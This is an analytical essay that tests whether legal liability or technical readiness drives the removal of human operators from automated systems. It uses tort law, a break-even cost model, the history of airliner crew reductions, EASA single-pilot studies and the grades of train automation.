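# Does legal liability or technical readiness decide when human operators are removed from automated systems?

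## The claim, and how liability could decide when an operator is removed

Many machines that can run by themselves still have a person overseeing them. Pilots monitor autopilots, drivers watch the road while software steers, and doctors sign readings that a program has made. An operator is the person who runs or watches an automated system and can intervene. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement in which a person watches, approves or can stop the system. Some metros run without drivers and some mining trucks run with empty cabs, but other operators have stayed for decades beside machines that do most of the work.

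The obvious explanation is that operators are removed when the system is technically ready, meaning that it performs the task alone, in real conditions, at least as safely as it does with an operator. A less obvious explanation is liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. An operator may bear part of the liability for an accident. If the operator is removed, that part passes to someone else, often the firm that made the decision. Such a firm therefore has a reason to keep an operator even when safety no longer requires one.

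The claim tested here is that a firm's decision to remove the operator depends more on who would be liable for an accident than on whether the machine is technically ready. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three American law professors, come closest to stating it in *Humans in the Loop*. They argue that as long as the law puts liability on the person involved at the moment of the accident, designers have an incentive to include such a person, even one who cannot affect the outcome. But this incentive may be too small to affect when firms remove operators.

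Testing the claim requires three facts about each system: when the machine was ready, when the operator left, and the liability share, meaning the fraction of an accident's cost that falls on whoever decides whether to keep the operator, both with the operator and without. The evidence supports the claim if operators stay after the machine is ready where removing them would shift the cost to the decision-maker, and leave once a law, a contract or an insurer relieves the decision-maker of that cost. The evidence weakens the claim if operators leave soon after the machine is ready regardless of who pays, or if something else explains the delays just as well.

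### The rival explanations

Most engineers would probably start from the rival view, that technical readiness decides when operators are removed, and some lawyers hold it too. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) treats running an organisation with no human oversight as "a question of technical feasibility". It argues that markets reward machines that outperform people, so oversight will erode in time, and that tort and contract law can deal with the resulting liability in the usual way.

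Permission is the licence, certificate or law needed to run a system legally without an operator. Some of these rules are older than the machines they now constrain. Crootof and colleagues cite the international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968, which require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it, and the rule that only certain professionals may write prescriptions. Newer laws deliberately require a person. Crootof and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Ben Green, who found more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. Permission rules can also encourage developers to keep an operator without requiring one. In the United States, medical software mostly avoids the Food and Drug Administration's approval process if a health professional can review its output before use. This gives developers a reason to keep the professional that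 is unrelated to who is liable for a mistake.

Wages and speed also give companies a reason to remove operators. Crootof and colleagues expect efficiency to push people out where the law is silent, and they give good examples. Trading algorithms act within millionths of a second, so the business would fail if a person had to approve each trade. YouTube removed over 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020, and automated flagging accounted for 5,711,586 of them. But the law also plays a part in YouTube's case, because American law generally shields platforms from liability for taking down lawful content. Replacing people with automated flagging therefore didn't change who was liable, and YouTube could base the decision on wages and speed.

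The last two factors are labour resistance and customer demand. Unions can strike or bargain over staffing, and passengers or patients may want a person there. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a scoring protocol for companies, includes such factors. It considers a retail branch adviser, in a role with 30 employees and customers who expect to meet a human. The role scores about 0.90 for the trust and morale the company would lose by automating it, and the protocol recommends keeping the job and giving the adviser better tools. This advice to managers shows that the motive is reasonable, but not that firms act on it.

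The rival explanations overlap with one another and with the claim about liability. A regulator may withhold permission because the machine is not ready, and a union may have most success where the public is already nervous. A parliament that permits driverless operation may settle liability in the same statute. So a case in which the operator stayed and liability was a problem proves little until other possible obstacles have been examined.

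### Who pays after an accident

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts often judge what is reasonable by a rule of thumb called the Learned Hand formula, which Htin describes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For example, if a $500 guard rail would have removed a 1% chance of a $100,000 injury, the expected loss is $1,000, so leaving the rail off is negligent.

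Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone was careless. Product liability makes a maker or seller liable for harm caused by a defective product, and vicarious liability makes an employer liable for what its employees do at work.

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, uses three crane accidents to show how these rules apply to the same injury. In the first, a crane operator misjudges the spot and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. The operator is liable in negligence, and possibly the operator's employer is too. In the second, a crane in normal use tips over onto a passer-by, and the maker and retailer are strictly liable, however carefully they built and sold it. In the third, a computer running the crane makes the same mistake as the operator in the first, but the law treats the accident like the second, as the result of a defective product. The National Academies,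 the American scientific advisory body, describe the same division in road accidents, where suits against drivers typically rest on negligence and suits against makers more often on strict product liability.

Abbott concludes that the current rules discourage automation because using a machine carries more liability than having a person do the same thing. He proposes judging the computer by the negligence standard once its supplier has shown that it is safer than a reasonable person.

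Two objections weaken this argument. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that American law on design defects changed in 1998, when the American Law Institute's guidance for judges adopted a test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. That test is closer to negligence than to strict liability, and complaints about driving software will often be complaints about its design. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, the engineer Philip Koopman goes further and argues that liability can favor removing the operator. Ordinary negligence suits apply to people, he says, so the victim of a machine with no driver has to bring a product liability case, which is expensive and gives the company the legal advantage. If he is right, a firm can reduce its liability costs by removing the operator. Both effects probably exist, and which one prevails probably depends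 on the size of the injury, since a death can justify the cost of expert witnesses but a dented bumper can't.

Firms can also move liability by agreement. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims, as when a maker promises to pay a hospital if the maker's software errs. Liability insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a premium. Htin notes that insurers in effect apply the Hand formula through their prices, since a firm will take a precaution when it costs less than the premium it saves. Keeping an operator is one such precaution. The rules, contracts and insurance that together settle who pays make up the liability regime, and the whole regime matters for the claim. For example, a statute that makes a maker strictly liable changes little for a customer the maker had already promised to indemnify.

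Liability law also changes as technology develops. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that technology has driven the large changes in American accident law. Railways and factory machines brought more severe injuries, and courts replaced an older strict standard with negligence. Factories helped to bring about workers' compensation, under which an injured employee need not prove fault. He attributes such changes to how frequent, severe and hard to prove the injuries are, and to how useful society thinks the technology is. This makes the claim harder to test. If lawmakers rewrite liability rules because driverless machines have become good and popular, the rules will change at about the same time as operators are removed, even though readiness caused both. Knowing which happened first helps only somewhat, since lawmakers can also act in anticipation.

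### Three levels of driving automation

Much of the evidence comes from cars, and writers on cars use a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering body SAE International introduced in January 2014. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped district of a city.

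Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, explain how the question a court would face depends on the vehicle's level of automation. Up to Level 2, the driver is expected to be legally responsible. At Level 3, a court must ask whether the vehicle, the driver, or neither was responsible for the crash. At Level 4, it asks only whether the vehicle was at fault. The level that engineers choose therefore also affects whom people will sue.

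A carmaker can be liable even when a driver is supervising, and its share of the liability rises when the driver may look away. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, reports that carmakers hold a driver who must supervise at all times fully responsible when the supervised system fails. She thinks this is probably wrong, because makers have worked hard in their marketing to win drivers' trust, and product liability law offers a route to shared responsibility when that trust is misplaced. According to a page on Tesla's autopilot from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2015), a maker at Level 2 might be liable in some states for making distraction easy or for failing to monitor the driver's attention. At Level 3 the maker is asserting that the car can cope without anyone watching, and it may face significant liability for any crash that a human driver or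 a better system would have prevented.

### Preventing accidents and absorbing blame

An operator can do two quite different jobs. One is to prevent accidents by noticing problems and stepping in. The other is to be the person everyone blames after an accident.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls an operator who does the second job a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She also uses the phrase "liability sponge" for operators' tendency to absorb responsibility that isn't clearly anyone else's.

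One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They decided there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident on its front page mainly to human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they had acted on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed, and the plant's managers had tolerated clogged filters for some time. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found a similar pattern in the history of autopilot and cruise control, where people remained responsible even as automation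 took over their work.

An operator can take the blame for a system's failure only if they seemed to be in control. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish infers that crumple zones form most easily just after a well-publicised accident, and where the operator could see that something was wrong.

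Designers might deliberately keep a human driver involved so that the driver takes the blame. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* says designers have an incentive to leave a driver just enough control for a court to find every crash the driver's fault. BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* suggests that car companies might avoid responsibility for self-driving cars by returning to systems that pass control back and forth, which would leave more drivers to blame. Both articles make predictions about motive, and neither gives an example of a company that did so.

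The claim can also easily confuse blame with payment. Elish states that her article concerns cultural perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The Three Mile Island operators were heavily blamed, but they could not have paid for a melted reactor core on their wages. Htin recounts that after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The driver bore the criminal responsibility and received most of the press coverage, but the company still paid. An operator saves a firm money only if the law makes the operator, or the operator's own insurer or employer, pay part of the damages, or leaves part of the loss with the victim.

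A person who mostly watches an automated system may prevent few accidents. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to estimate how much of a system's outcome is attributable to the human. The human's share was often low, even when the design gave the human major functions. The model assumes that conditions stay constant and that the abilities of human and machine are fully known, so it is more a guide to what can happen than a measurement. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot through a simulated fire instead of taking a clearly marked exit, even though they had seen the robot malfunction earlier. Where operators defer to machines like this, most of their remaining value to a firm may be in absorbing blame.

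### A break-even model

A little algebra separates the two jobs. Let the operator cost the decision-maker *w* a year. The yearly probability of an accident is *p1* with the operator and *p0* without, and an accident does harm worth *H*. The decision-maker's liability share is *s1* with the operator and *s0* without. Its expected accident bill is then *s1·p1·H* if the operator stays and *s0·p0·H* if the operator goes. Removal pays when the saving is larger than the rise in the bill:

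*w > s0·p0·H − s1·p1·H*

Adding and subtracting *s1·p0·H* splits the right-hand side in two:

*w > s1·(p0 − p1)·H + (s0 − s1)·p0·H*

The term with *(p0 − p1)* reflects capability. It is negative, and so favours removal, once the machine is safer without an operator. The term with *(s0 − s1)* reflects the shift of liability, which is the extra fraction of each remaining accident's cost that the decision-maker must pay because no operator is left to share it. Technical readiness means that *p0* is no greater than *p1*, whatever the liability shares are.

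Suppose an accident would do $1,000,000 of harm. With an operator, the chance of an accident is 1% a year and the firm pays a fifth of the cost. Without one, the chance falls to 0.5%, but the firm pays the full cost. The machine is more than ready technically, since removing the operator would halve the accident rate. Yet the firm's expected accident cost would rise from $2,000 to $5,000 a year, because the lower accident rate saves it $1,000 while the shift in liability adds $4,000. The firm would therefore keep an operator who costs it less than $3,000 a year, but remove one who costs $60,000.

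Other values give quite different results with the same accident:

| Situation | Accident risk, with and without operator | Firm's share, with and without | Firm's yearly bill, with and without | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator carries most of the cost | 1%, 0.5% | 0.2, 1 | $2,000, $5,000 | Stays if costing under $3,000 |
| Operator is an employee | 1%, 0.5% | 1, 1 | $10,000, $5,000 | Goes, even if unpaid |
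| Employee, machine not ready | 1%, 2% | 1, 1 | $10,000, $20,000 | Stays if costing under $10,000 |
| Employee, machine not ready, firm shielded once the operator is gone | 1%, 2% | 1, 0.2 | $10,000, $4,000 | Goes, even if unpaid |

If the firm pays for all the harm with or without an operator, removing the operator shifts no liability, and only safety and wages affect the decision. This is the more usual calculation. For example, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) adds the cost of automation, the cost of oversight and the whole expected harm, and looks for the level of automation with the lowest total. It includes no liability share, so it describes what a firm would do if it bore all the harm itself.

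The last row of the table illustrates Koopman's worry: accidents double, and the firm still gains by removing the operator. Brookings' *When medical robots fail* defends strict liability as a deterrent to automating too early in fields that still need human expertise. Liability can also push out a competent person. Crootof and colleagues discuss an argument by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that once medical software performs well enough, following it will become the legal standard of care. A doctor who overruled the software and turned out to be wrong would then be liable, so doctors might stay involved but have less and less reason to disagree with it.

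A salary of $60,000 is large compared with these bills. With the shares and probabilities in the first row, the harm from one accident would have to exceed $20 million for liability alone to keep such an operator in place. Aircraft and trains can do that much damage, but a delivery robot hardly could. However, *w* is a cost per machine, so an operator who watches more than twenty machines from a control room costs less than $3,000 for each and becomes worth keeping again if the firm's share stays low. One person watching that many machines may not prevent much harm, though. Some firms also pay their operators nothing. A carmaker's customers drive its cars themselves, so *w* is only the extra they would pay to be free to do something else.

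An economist would object that the firm could bargain with whoever bears the rest of the harm. In the first row, the total expected harm with the operator is $10,000, of which the firm pays $2,000. Suppose the operator is the firm's customer and bears the other $8,000. A product that needs no operator would save the customer $8,000 and cost the firm only $3,000 more, so both would gain from any price increase between $3,000 and $8,000. They should therefore agree to the change, and liability should not delay the operator's removal.

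The objection is valid and narrows the claim. Liability can keep an unneeded operator in place only where something prevents the bargain. Drivers may not expect to crash, so they don't see the $8,000 as a saving. Their insurers may charge the same premium either way. Or the $8,000 loss may fall on victims who can't recover it because the person they could sue has no money.

Or the firm may fear that an accident without an operator will cost more than the same accident with one. Marchant and Bazzi expect this for cars. They reason that a vehicle that can see in the dark and react at once could arguably have avoided almost any collision, so people will sue its maker even over crashes that someone else caused, and that jurors will be hard on an exotic technology. In one case they mention, a motorcyclist ran into a General Motors self-driving car in San Francisco in 2017. Police put the fault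 on him alone in their report, but the company still settled. One settlement on undisclosed terms is weak evidence, and no Level 3 or Level 4 car was on sale to consumers when they wrote. But if juries did award $3 million against a maker where they would award $1 million against a driver, the bill without an operator in the example would be $15,000 instead of $5,000, which would leave no room for a bargain.

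Delay also harms the public. Abbott imagines a human driver who causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer that causes one per billion, each driving ten billion miles. Together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101. Leaving the computer as it is and replacing the human with a second one like it reduces the total to 20. Once a machine is much safer than a person, replacing the person sooner prevents far more deaths than improving the machine further.

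### Predictions and omissions

The model's main prediction is that liability's effect on removal depends on who the operator is. An employer is usually liable for its employee, so its share of liability is high with or without the operator, and removal should shift that share only slightly. The removal of train or truck drivers on a payroll should therefore depend on readiness, wages, permission and union strength, with liability adding little. The shift should be large where the operator is a customer, an independent professional or a user, because that person or their insurer was paying for part of the harm. These operators should stay after the machine is ready and begin to leave when a statute, an indemnity or an insurance policy changes the shares. It would also support the claim if an employer had removed its operators as soon as a maker agreed to indemnify it, with the machine no better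 than the year before. A customer-operator who left as soon as the machine was ready, under an unchanged liability regime, would be evidence against it.

Permission works differently from everything else in the model. If the law requires a person on board, the operator stays at any wage and under any division of liability, so the inequality doesn't affect the outcome. Liability and readiness can be competing explanations only where the law allows the operator to be removed. An insurer that refuses cover at any premium can have much the same effect as a legal ban, even where no law requires an operator.

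It is also hard to tell when a system became ready. Abbott notes that tests before a product goes on sale can fail to predict how it performs in use, and a firm learns *p0* for certain mainly by running the machine without an operator. An operator who seems to have stayed five years after the system was ready may only have stayed five years after the firm announced that it was.

The model omits reputation and criminal law. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human presence may spare a firm public censure, and that market forces and social norms may therefore keep people in place. The threat of prison does not fit into *H*, and no insurer or employer can serve a prison sentence on someone's behalf. An executive might keep an operator on so that the executive is never the nearest person to a death.

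The model also assumes that the firm can pay. If the firm in the first row has only $300,000 and no insurance, it can still pay the $200,000 it owes after an accident with the operator, so its expected bill remains $2,000. Without the operator it owes $1,000,000 but can lose only the $300,000 it has, so its expected bill is $1,500. The firm therefore has a small reason to remove the operator, even though the same liability would have made a richer firm hesitate.

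## Airliners: capable autopilots and two pilots

Airline pilots are employees, so the airline pays for an accident whether one, two or three people were flying. The break-even model therefore predicts that liability has little effect on how many pilots an airline puts in a cockpit. Airliners are still a useful test because autopilots could do much of the flying very early, and because airlines have already removed one operator, the flight engineer.

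### What autopilots could do, and when

In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of a safety competition in Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on a wing. A gyroscopic stabiliser kept the wings level by sensing the aircraft's tilt and moving the control surfaces to correct it. In September 1947 an American military C-54 transport crossed the Atlantic from Newfoundland to England under automatic control, including take-off and landing, with a crew on board to watch. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers.

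These flights showed what was possible in chosen conditions, but technical readiness requires more than that. To land automatically in this way, an aircraft follows radio beams from an instrument landing system beside the runway. Sixteen years after the Trident's landing, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, noted that many American airports with airline service had no such system.

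Some small aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot has stopped responding. It then picks an airport, flies there and lands. In December 2025 a King Air turboprop landed this way near Denver after losing cabin pressure. This was the system's first known use in a real emergency. Both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on.

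Automation can therefore handle most routine flying, but it may not handle failures and surprises. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), judge that automation still can't match a trained pilot's decisions in unpredictable emergencies. If they are right, airliners have never been ready to fly without a pilot, so only the smaller crew reductions, from three people to two and from two to one, can test whether liability or technical readiness decides when operators are removed.

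### The pilot in command

Under US federal aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. The rule makes no exception for time spent on autopilot. It gives the regulator someone to discipline and a plaintiff a duty to cite, though it doesn't settle who pays damages. Each flight has one pilot in command, whatever the size of the crew, so an airline that removes a flight engineer or a co-pilot still has the person the rule holds responsible.

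Elish and Hwang expected no legal crisis over driverless cars, based on the history of autopilot litigation. The cases they collect include suits against an airline (*Nelson v. American Airlines*), the federal government (*Klein v. United States*), an aerospace company (*Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*) and a maker of light aircraft (*Federal Insurance v. Piper*). In *Nelson*, a passenger was hurt while the aircraft was on autopilot, and in 1968 a California appeals court allowed an inference that the airline was negligent. The airline could rebut it by showing that the autopilot had not caused the injury or that the cause could not have been prevented.

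So a pilot may serve as a moral crumple zone, but the pilot's negligence doesn't shield the airline, which is vicariously liable for it.

### How airlines removed the flight engineer

Flight engineers monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems from their own panel in the cockpit. McLucas and colleagues' chronology shows how much the use of flight engineers depended on regulation. In 1947, after a series of accidents, federal regulators held hearings on crew size. Pilots and engineers wanted a third person in the cockpit, but most manufacturers and airlines did not. A 1948 rule required a flight engineer on all transport aircraft certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds, so the first American jet airliners, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, had crews of three.

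In April 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Douglas had sent the agency photographs of a two-person DC-9 cockpit in May 1963, so the design came before the new rule.

The 737 then became close to a natural experiment, because some airlines flew it with two people and others with three. In 1970 a federal arbitration panel put a third crew member on United's 737s for the length of the next union contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier accepted the same arrangement. Aloha won the right to fly with two in 1971, when an arbitrator noted its light traffic and fair weather. Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in their 1976 contract. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and they accepted the cut only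 in 1979, after President Carter appointed an emergency board. That left United and Western as the only American airlines flying the 737 with three.

These airlines flew the same aircraft under the same certificate, and each was liable for its own crews. Liability and the aircraft's capability therefore can't easily explain why one airline had removed the third crew member by 1971 and another still had one in 1981, but union bargaining explains it well. Safety was also part of the bargaining. Arbitrators in the United dispute found that a third pilot would make the 737 safer during its introduction, even if two should eventually be enough.

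### The task force of 1981

The dispute reached the White House after the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new and longer version of the DC-9, for two pilots in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected strongly. In March 1981 President Reagan gave three people 120 days to report on whether two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, chaired the group, and the other members were a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general.

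Their staff compiled a list of 230 accidents involving American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
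| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which had crews of three. The last row favours the larger crews. The task force gave more weight to departures than to hours because most accidents happen near airports, where a long flight spends little of its time. It found no safety advantage for either crew size in the accident record. By then crews of two had made more than 19 million departures.

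Other evidence favoured the union. In voluntary safety reports, crews of two reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than crews of three. In 37% of the near-collisions that crews of three reported seeing in time to take evasive action, the third member saw the other aircraft first. The task force declined to base a conclusion on these reports because nobody had verified them and its staff often had to infer the crew size.

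The evidence on workload was weaker. Douglas and the FAA had test-flown the DC-9-80 for more than 1,000 hours. These tests included a "mini-airline" in which their pilots flew realistic routes for three days in a row with simulated failures. Douglas also timed the crew's tasks, which measures physical effort but not mental strain. ALPA objected that the pilots had made many errors even when they were not busy, and that the FAA had refused a full simulation of difficult airline flights. ALPA also submitted its own comparison of crew duties, which showed a higher workload on the DC-9-80 than on aircraft with three crew members. The task force accepted some of the criticisms but found no better established method that the FAA could have required. It also found that much of ALPA's comparison concerned duties before take-off and after landing, when crews are rarely short of time.

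The members unanimously found that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that safety did not justify adding a third. They expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, if certification confirmed it. U.S. airlines later flew the 757 and 767 with two pilots, and flight engineers disappeared as the older jets retired.

McLucas and colleagues set out both sides' arguments at length, and liability is not among them. This omission is weak evidence on its own, since the president had asked only about safety. But nearly all the airlines wanted the smaller crew, and they should have hesitated if removing a crew member had exposed them to much more liability.

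Judging by accident rates, jets were probably ready for two-person crews in the late 1960s, but some newly designed aircraft kept a third crew member until the early 1980s. Lack of permission caused the delay before 1965, and union contracts caused much of it afterwards.

### From two pilots to one

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and in any jet. Manufacturers approached EASA about relaxing this requirement. They proposed starting with long flights, on which one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, and perhaps later using a single pilot for the whole flight.

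EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether the first step could be as safe as current practice. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments with airline crews. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and system failures. The resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed. The researchers then went through everything a crew may have to deal with while cruising, from bad weather to a hijacking, and asked what would be different with one person at the controls.

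Several of the hazards concern the pilot's body:

- **Incapacity.** In an older simulator study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacity, and a steward who looks in every 15 minutes would be much slower.
- **Fatigue.** In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
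- **Waking.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, which is less than the planned 150 minutes.

A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot came back. Crews did handle an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal operation, but the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

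EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that smaller crews are as safe as two pilots. This finding does not prove that smaller crews are dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to install, so the study could assume little benefit from them. EASA now intends to develop new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots and to consider smaller crews only after that technology has proved effective.

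A single pilot for the whole flight is harder to justify. The second report, by Rutten and colleagues, cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all of them in aircraft with one pilot. An airliner with one pilot would therefore have to notice the pilot's collapse almost at once, then choose an airport and land there by itself. In practice, according to the report, it would have to be able to fly autonomously. So an airliner must be nearly ready to fly without a pilot before it is ready to fly with only one, which helps explain why this step has taken so much longer than removing the flight engineer.

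Unions oppose the change, as they did in 1981. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls any reduction in pilots "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

### The Citation decision of 2026

A decision in September 2026 shows how much can depend on an aircraft's certificate. Some versions of the Cessna Citation 500 series, a small business jet, are certified under the rules for small aeroplanes, and one pilot may fly them with the right equipment. Other versions are certified under the stricter rules for transport aircraft and need two pilots. For more than forty years, the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly the transport versions too. When it granted the first exemption in 1984, the FAA said that no data specifically showed one pilot in the small-aeroplane versions to be less safe than two in the transport versions, and that an exemption would give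 operators more flexibility and lower costs.

FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ends this practice, citing safety concerns and widespread failure to comply with the exemptions' conditions. The change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Industry groups have asked the agency to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). By late October the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights, possibly through a supplementary certificate for modified aircraft (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

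A second pilot returned to the cockpit that September because the permission to fly with one pilot changed. The aircraft and the rules on who pays for a crash stayed the same.

### Whether liability changes when a pilot goes

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs airlines' liability to passengers on most international flights, and its rules do not depend on how many pilots are aboard. An airline must pay for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on board, without any proof of fault, up to a limit of 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000), which has applied since the end of 2024. Above the limit, the airline can avoid liability only by proving that neither it nor its employees or agents were negligent, or that a third party alone was at fault.

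In the break-even model, the airline's share is close to 1 with or without the second pilot, so the term for the shift of liability almost vanishes. The airline then has only to compare the pilot's wages with the added risk. For a rough calculation, suppose the second pilot costs $1,500 per flight, and a crash kills 200 passengers, costs $1 million for each and destroys a $100 million aircraft, for a total of $300 million. Removing the pilot would save money unless it added more than one crash in every 200,000 flights, or five per million. The total rate of fatal accidents in McLucas and colleagues' data stayed between zero and one per million departures in the 1970s. An airline that considered only wages and accident bills could therefore remove the second pilot even if this made flying several times more dangerous.

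Airlines have more to lose than this, because a crash also frightens away customers. McLucas and colleagues thought that fear of lost revenue gave airlines and manufacturers good reason not to cut crews too far. The saving is also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit from solo cruising unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours. They reviewed an airline's costs, including insurance, and expected most not to change, with training the main exception. But the calculation still suggests that liability, even when the airline bears all of it, is too small to explain why every airliner has two pilots.

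Removing the last pilot could shift liability from the airline to the manufacturer. If an airliner flew with no pilot and its software failed, the airline might prove that none of its people had been negligent. It would then owe nothing above the Montreal limit, and the passengers' families would sue the manufacturer for the rest. If liability decided when pilots are removed, manufacturers should therefore oppose smaller crews, yet they asked EASA to allow them.

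This counts only moderately against the claim, because manufacturers have asked to go from two pilots to one, and they could still blame the remaining pilot. It is doubtful, though, how much being able to blame a pilot helps a manufacturer. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019 with two pilots aboard, Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the dead and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline.

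Certification fits the record better. American airlines removed the third crew member from new types of jet only after the weight rule ended, and they have kept two pilots under rules that require at least two. Permission depends partly on readiness, since the FAA must certify a design that meets its standards, and the 1965 workload test was meant to measure whether two people were enough. But the two-pilot minimum also reflects how many people a crash would kill. Rutten and colleagues explain that regulators accept one pilot in small aircraft partly because fewer lives are at stake, and that a large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers. A regulator that reasons this way will demand more of a large aircraft than of a small one with the same autopilot, regardless of who would pay for a crash.

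Cargo aircraft may lose their pilots first because they carry no passengers. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for freight, with nobody on board. A pilot supervised from the ground, so the flight still had a human operator.

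## Trains: driverless metros, and main lines that kept their drivers

Train drivers, like airline pilots, are employees, so the break-even model again predicts that liability has little effect on whether they stay. Trains are a better test of this prediction than airliners. No airline flies without a pilot, but dozens of metros and one large freight railway run trains without a driver aboard. Other railways, some in the same countries and under the same liability law, have kept their drivers.

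### Grades of train automation

Rail engineers use an international scale of grades of automation (GoA). At GoA 0 a driver goes by sight, as on a tram. From GoA 1 upwards the signalling ensures a safe route and keeps trains apart. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail safety regulator, divides the remaining work like this:

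| Grade | Driving | Watching the track | Doors | Emergencies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | Driver, with some automatic speed control | Driver | Driver | Driver | Piccadilly line, London |
| GoA 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver | Victoria line, London |
| GoA 3 | System | System | Attendant or system | Attendant | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| GoA 4 | System | System | System | System, control-room staff or both | Line 1, Paris |

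GoA 2 needs signalling that can control a train's speed throughout the journey and equipment that can accelerate and brake the train. At GoA 3 the system must also prevent collisions with people and objects, so the railway has to keep them off the track or detect them there. An attendant still rides on the train to deal with a fire or a breakdown.

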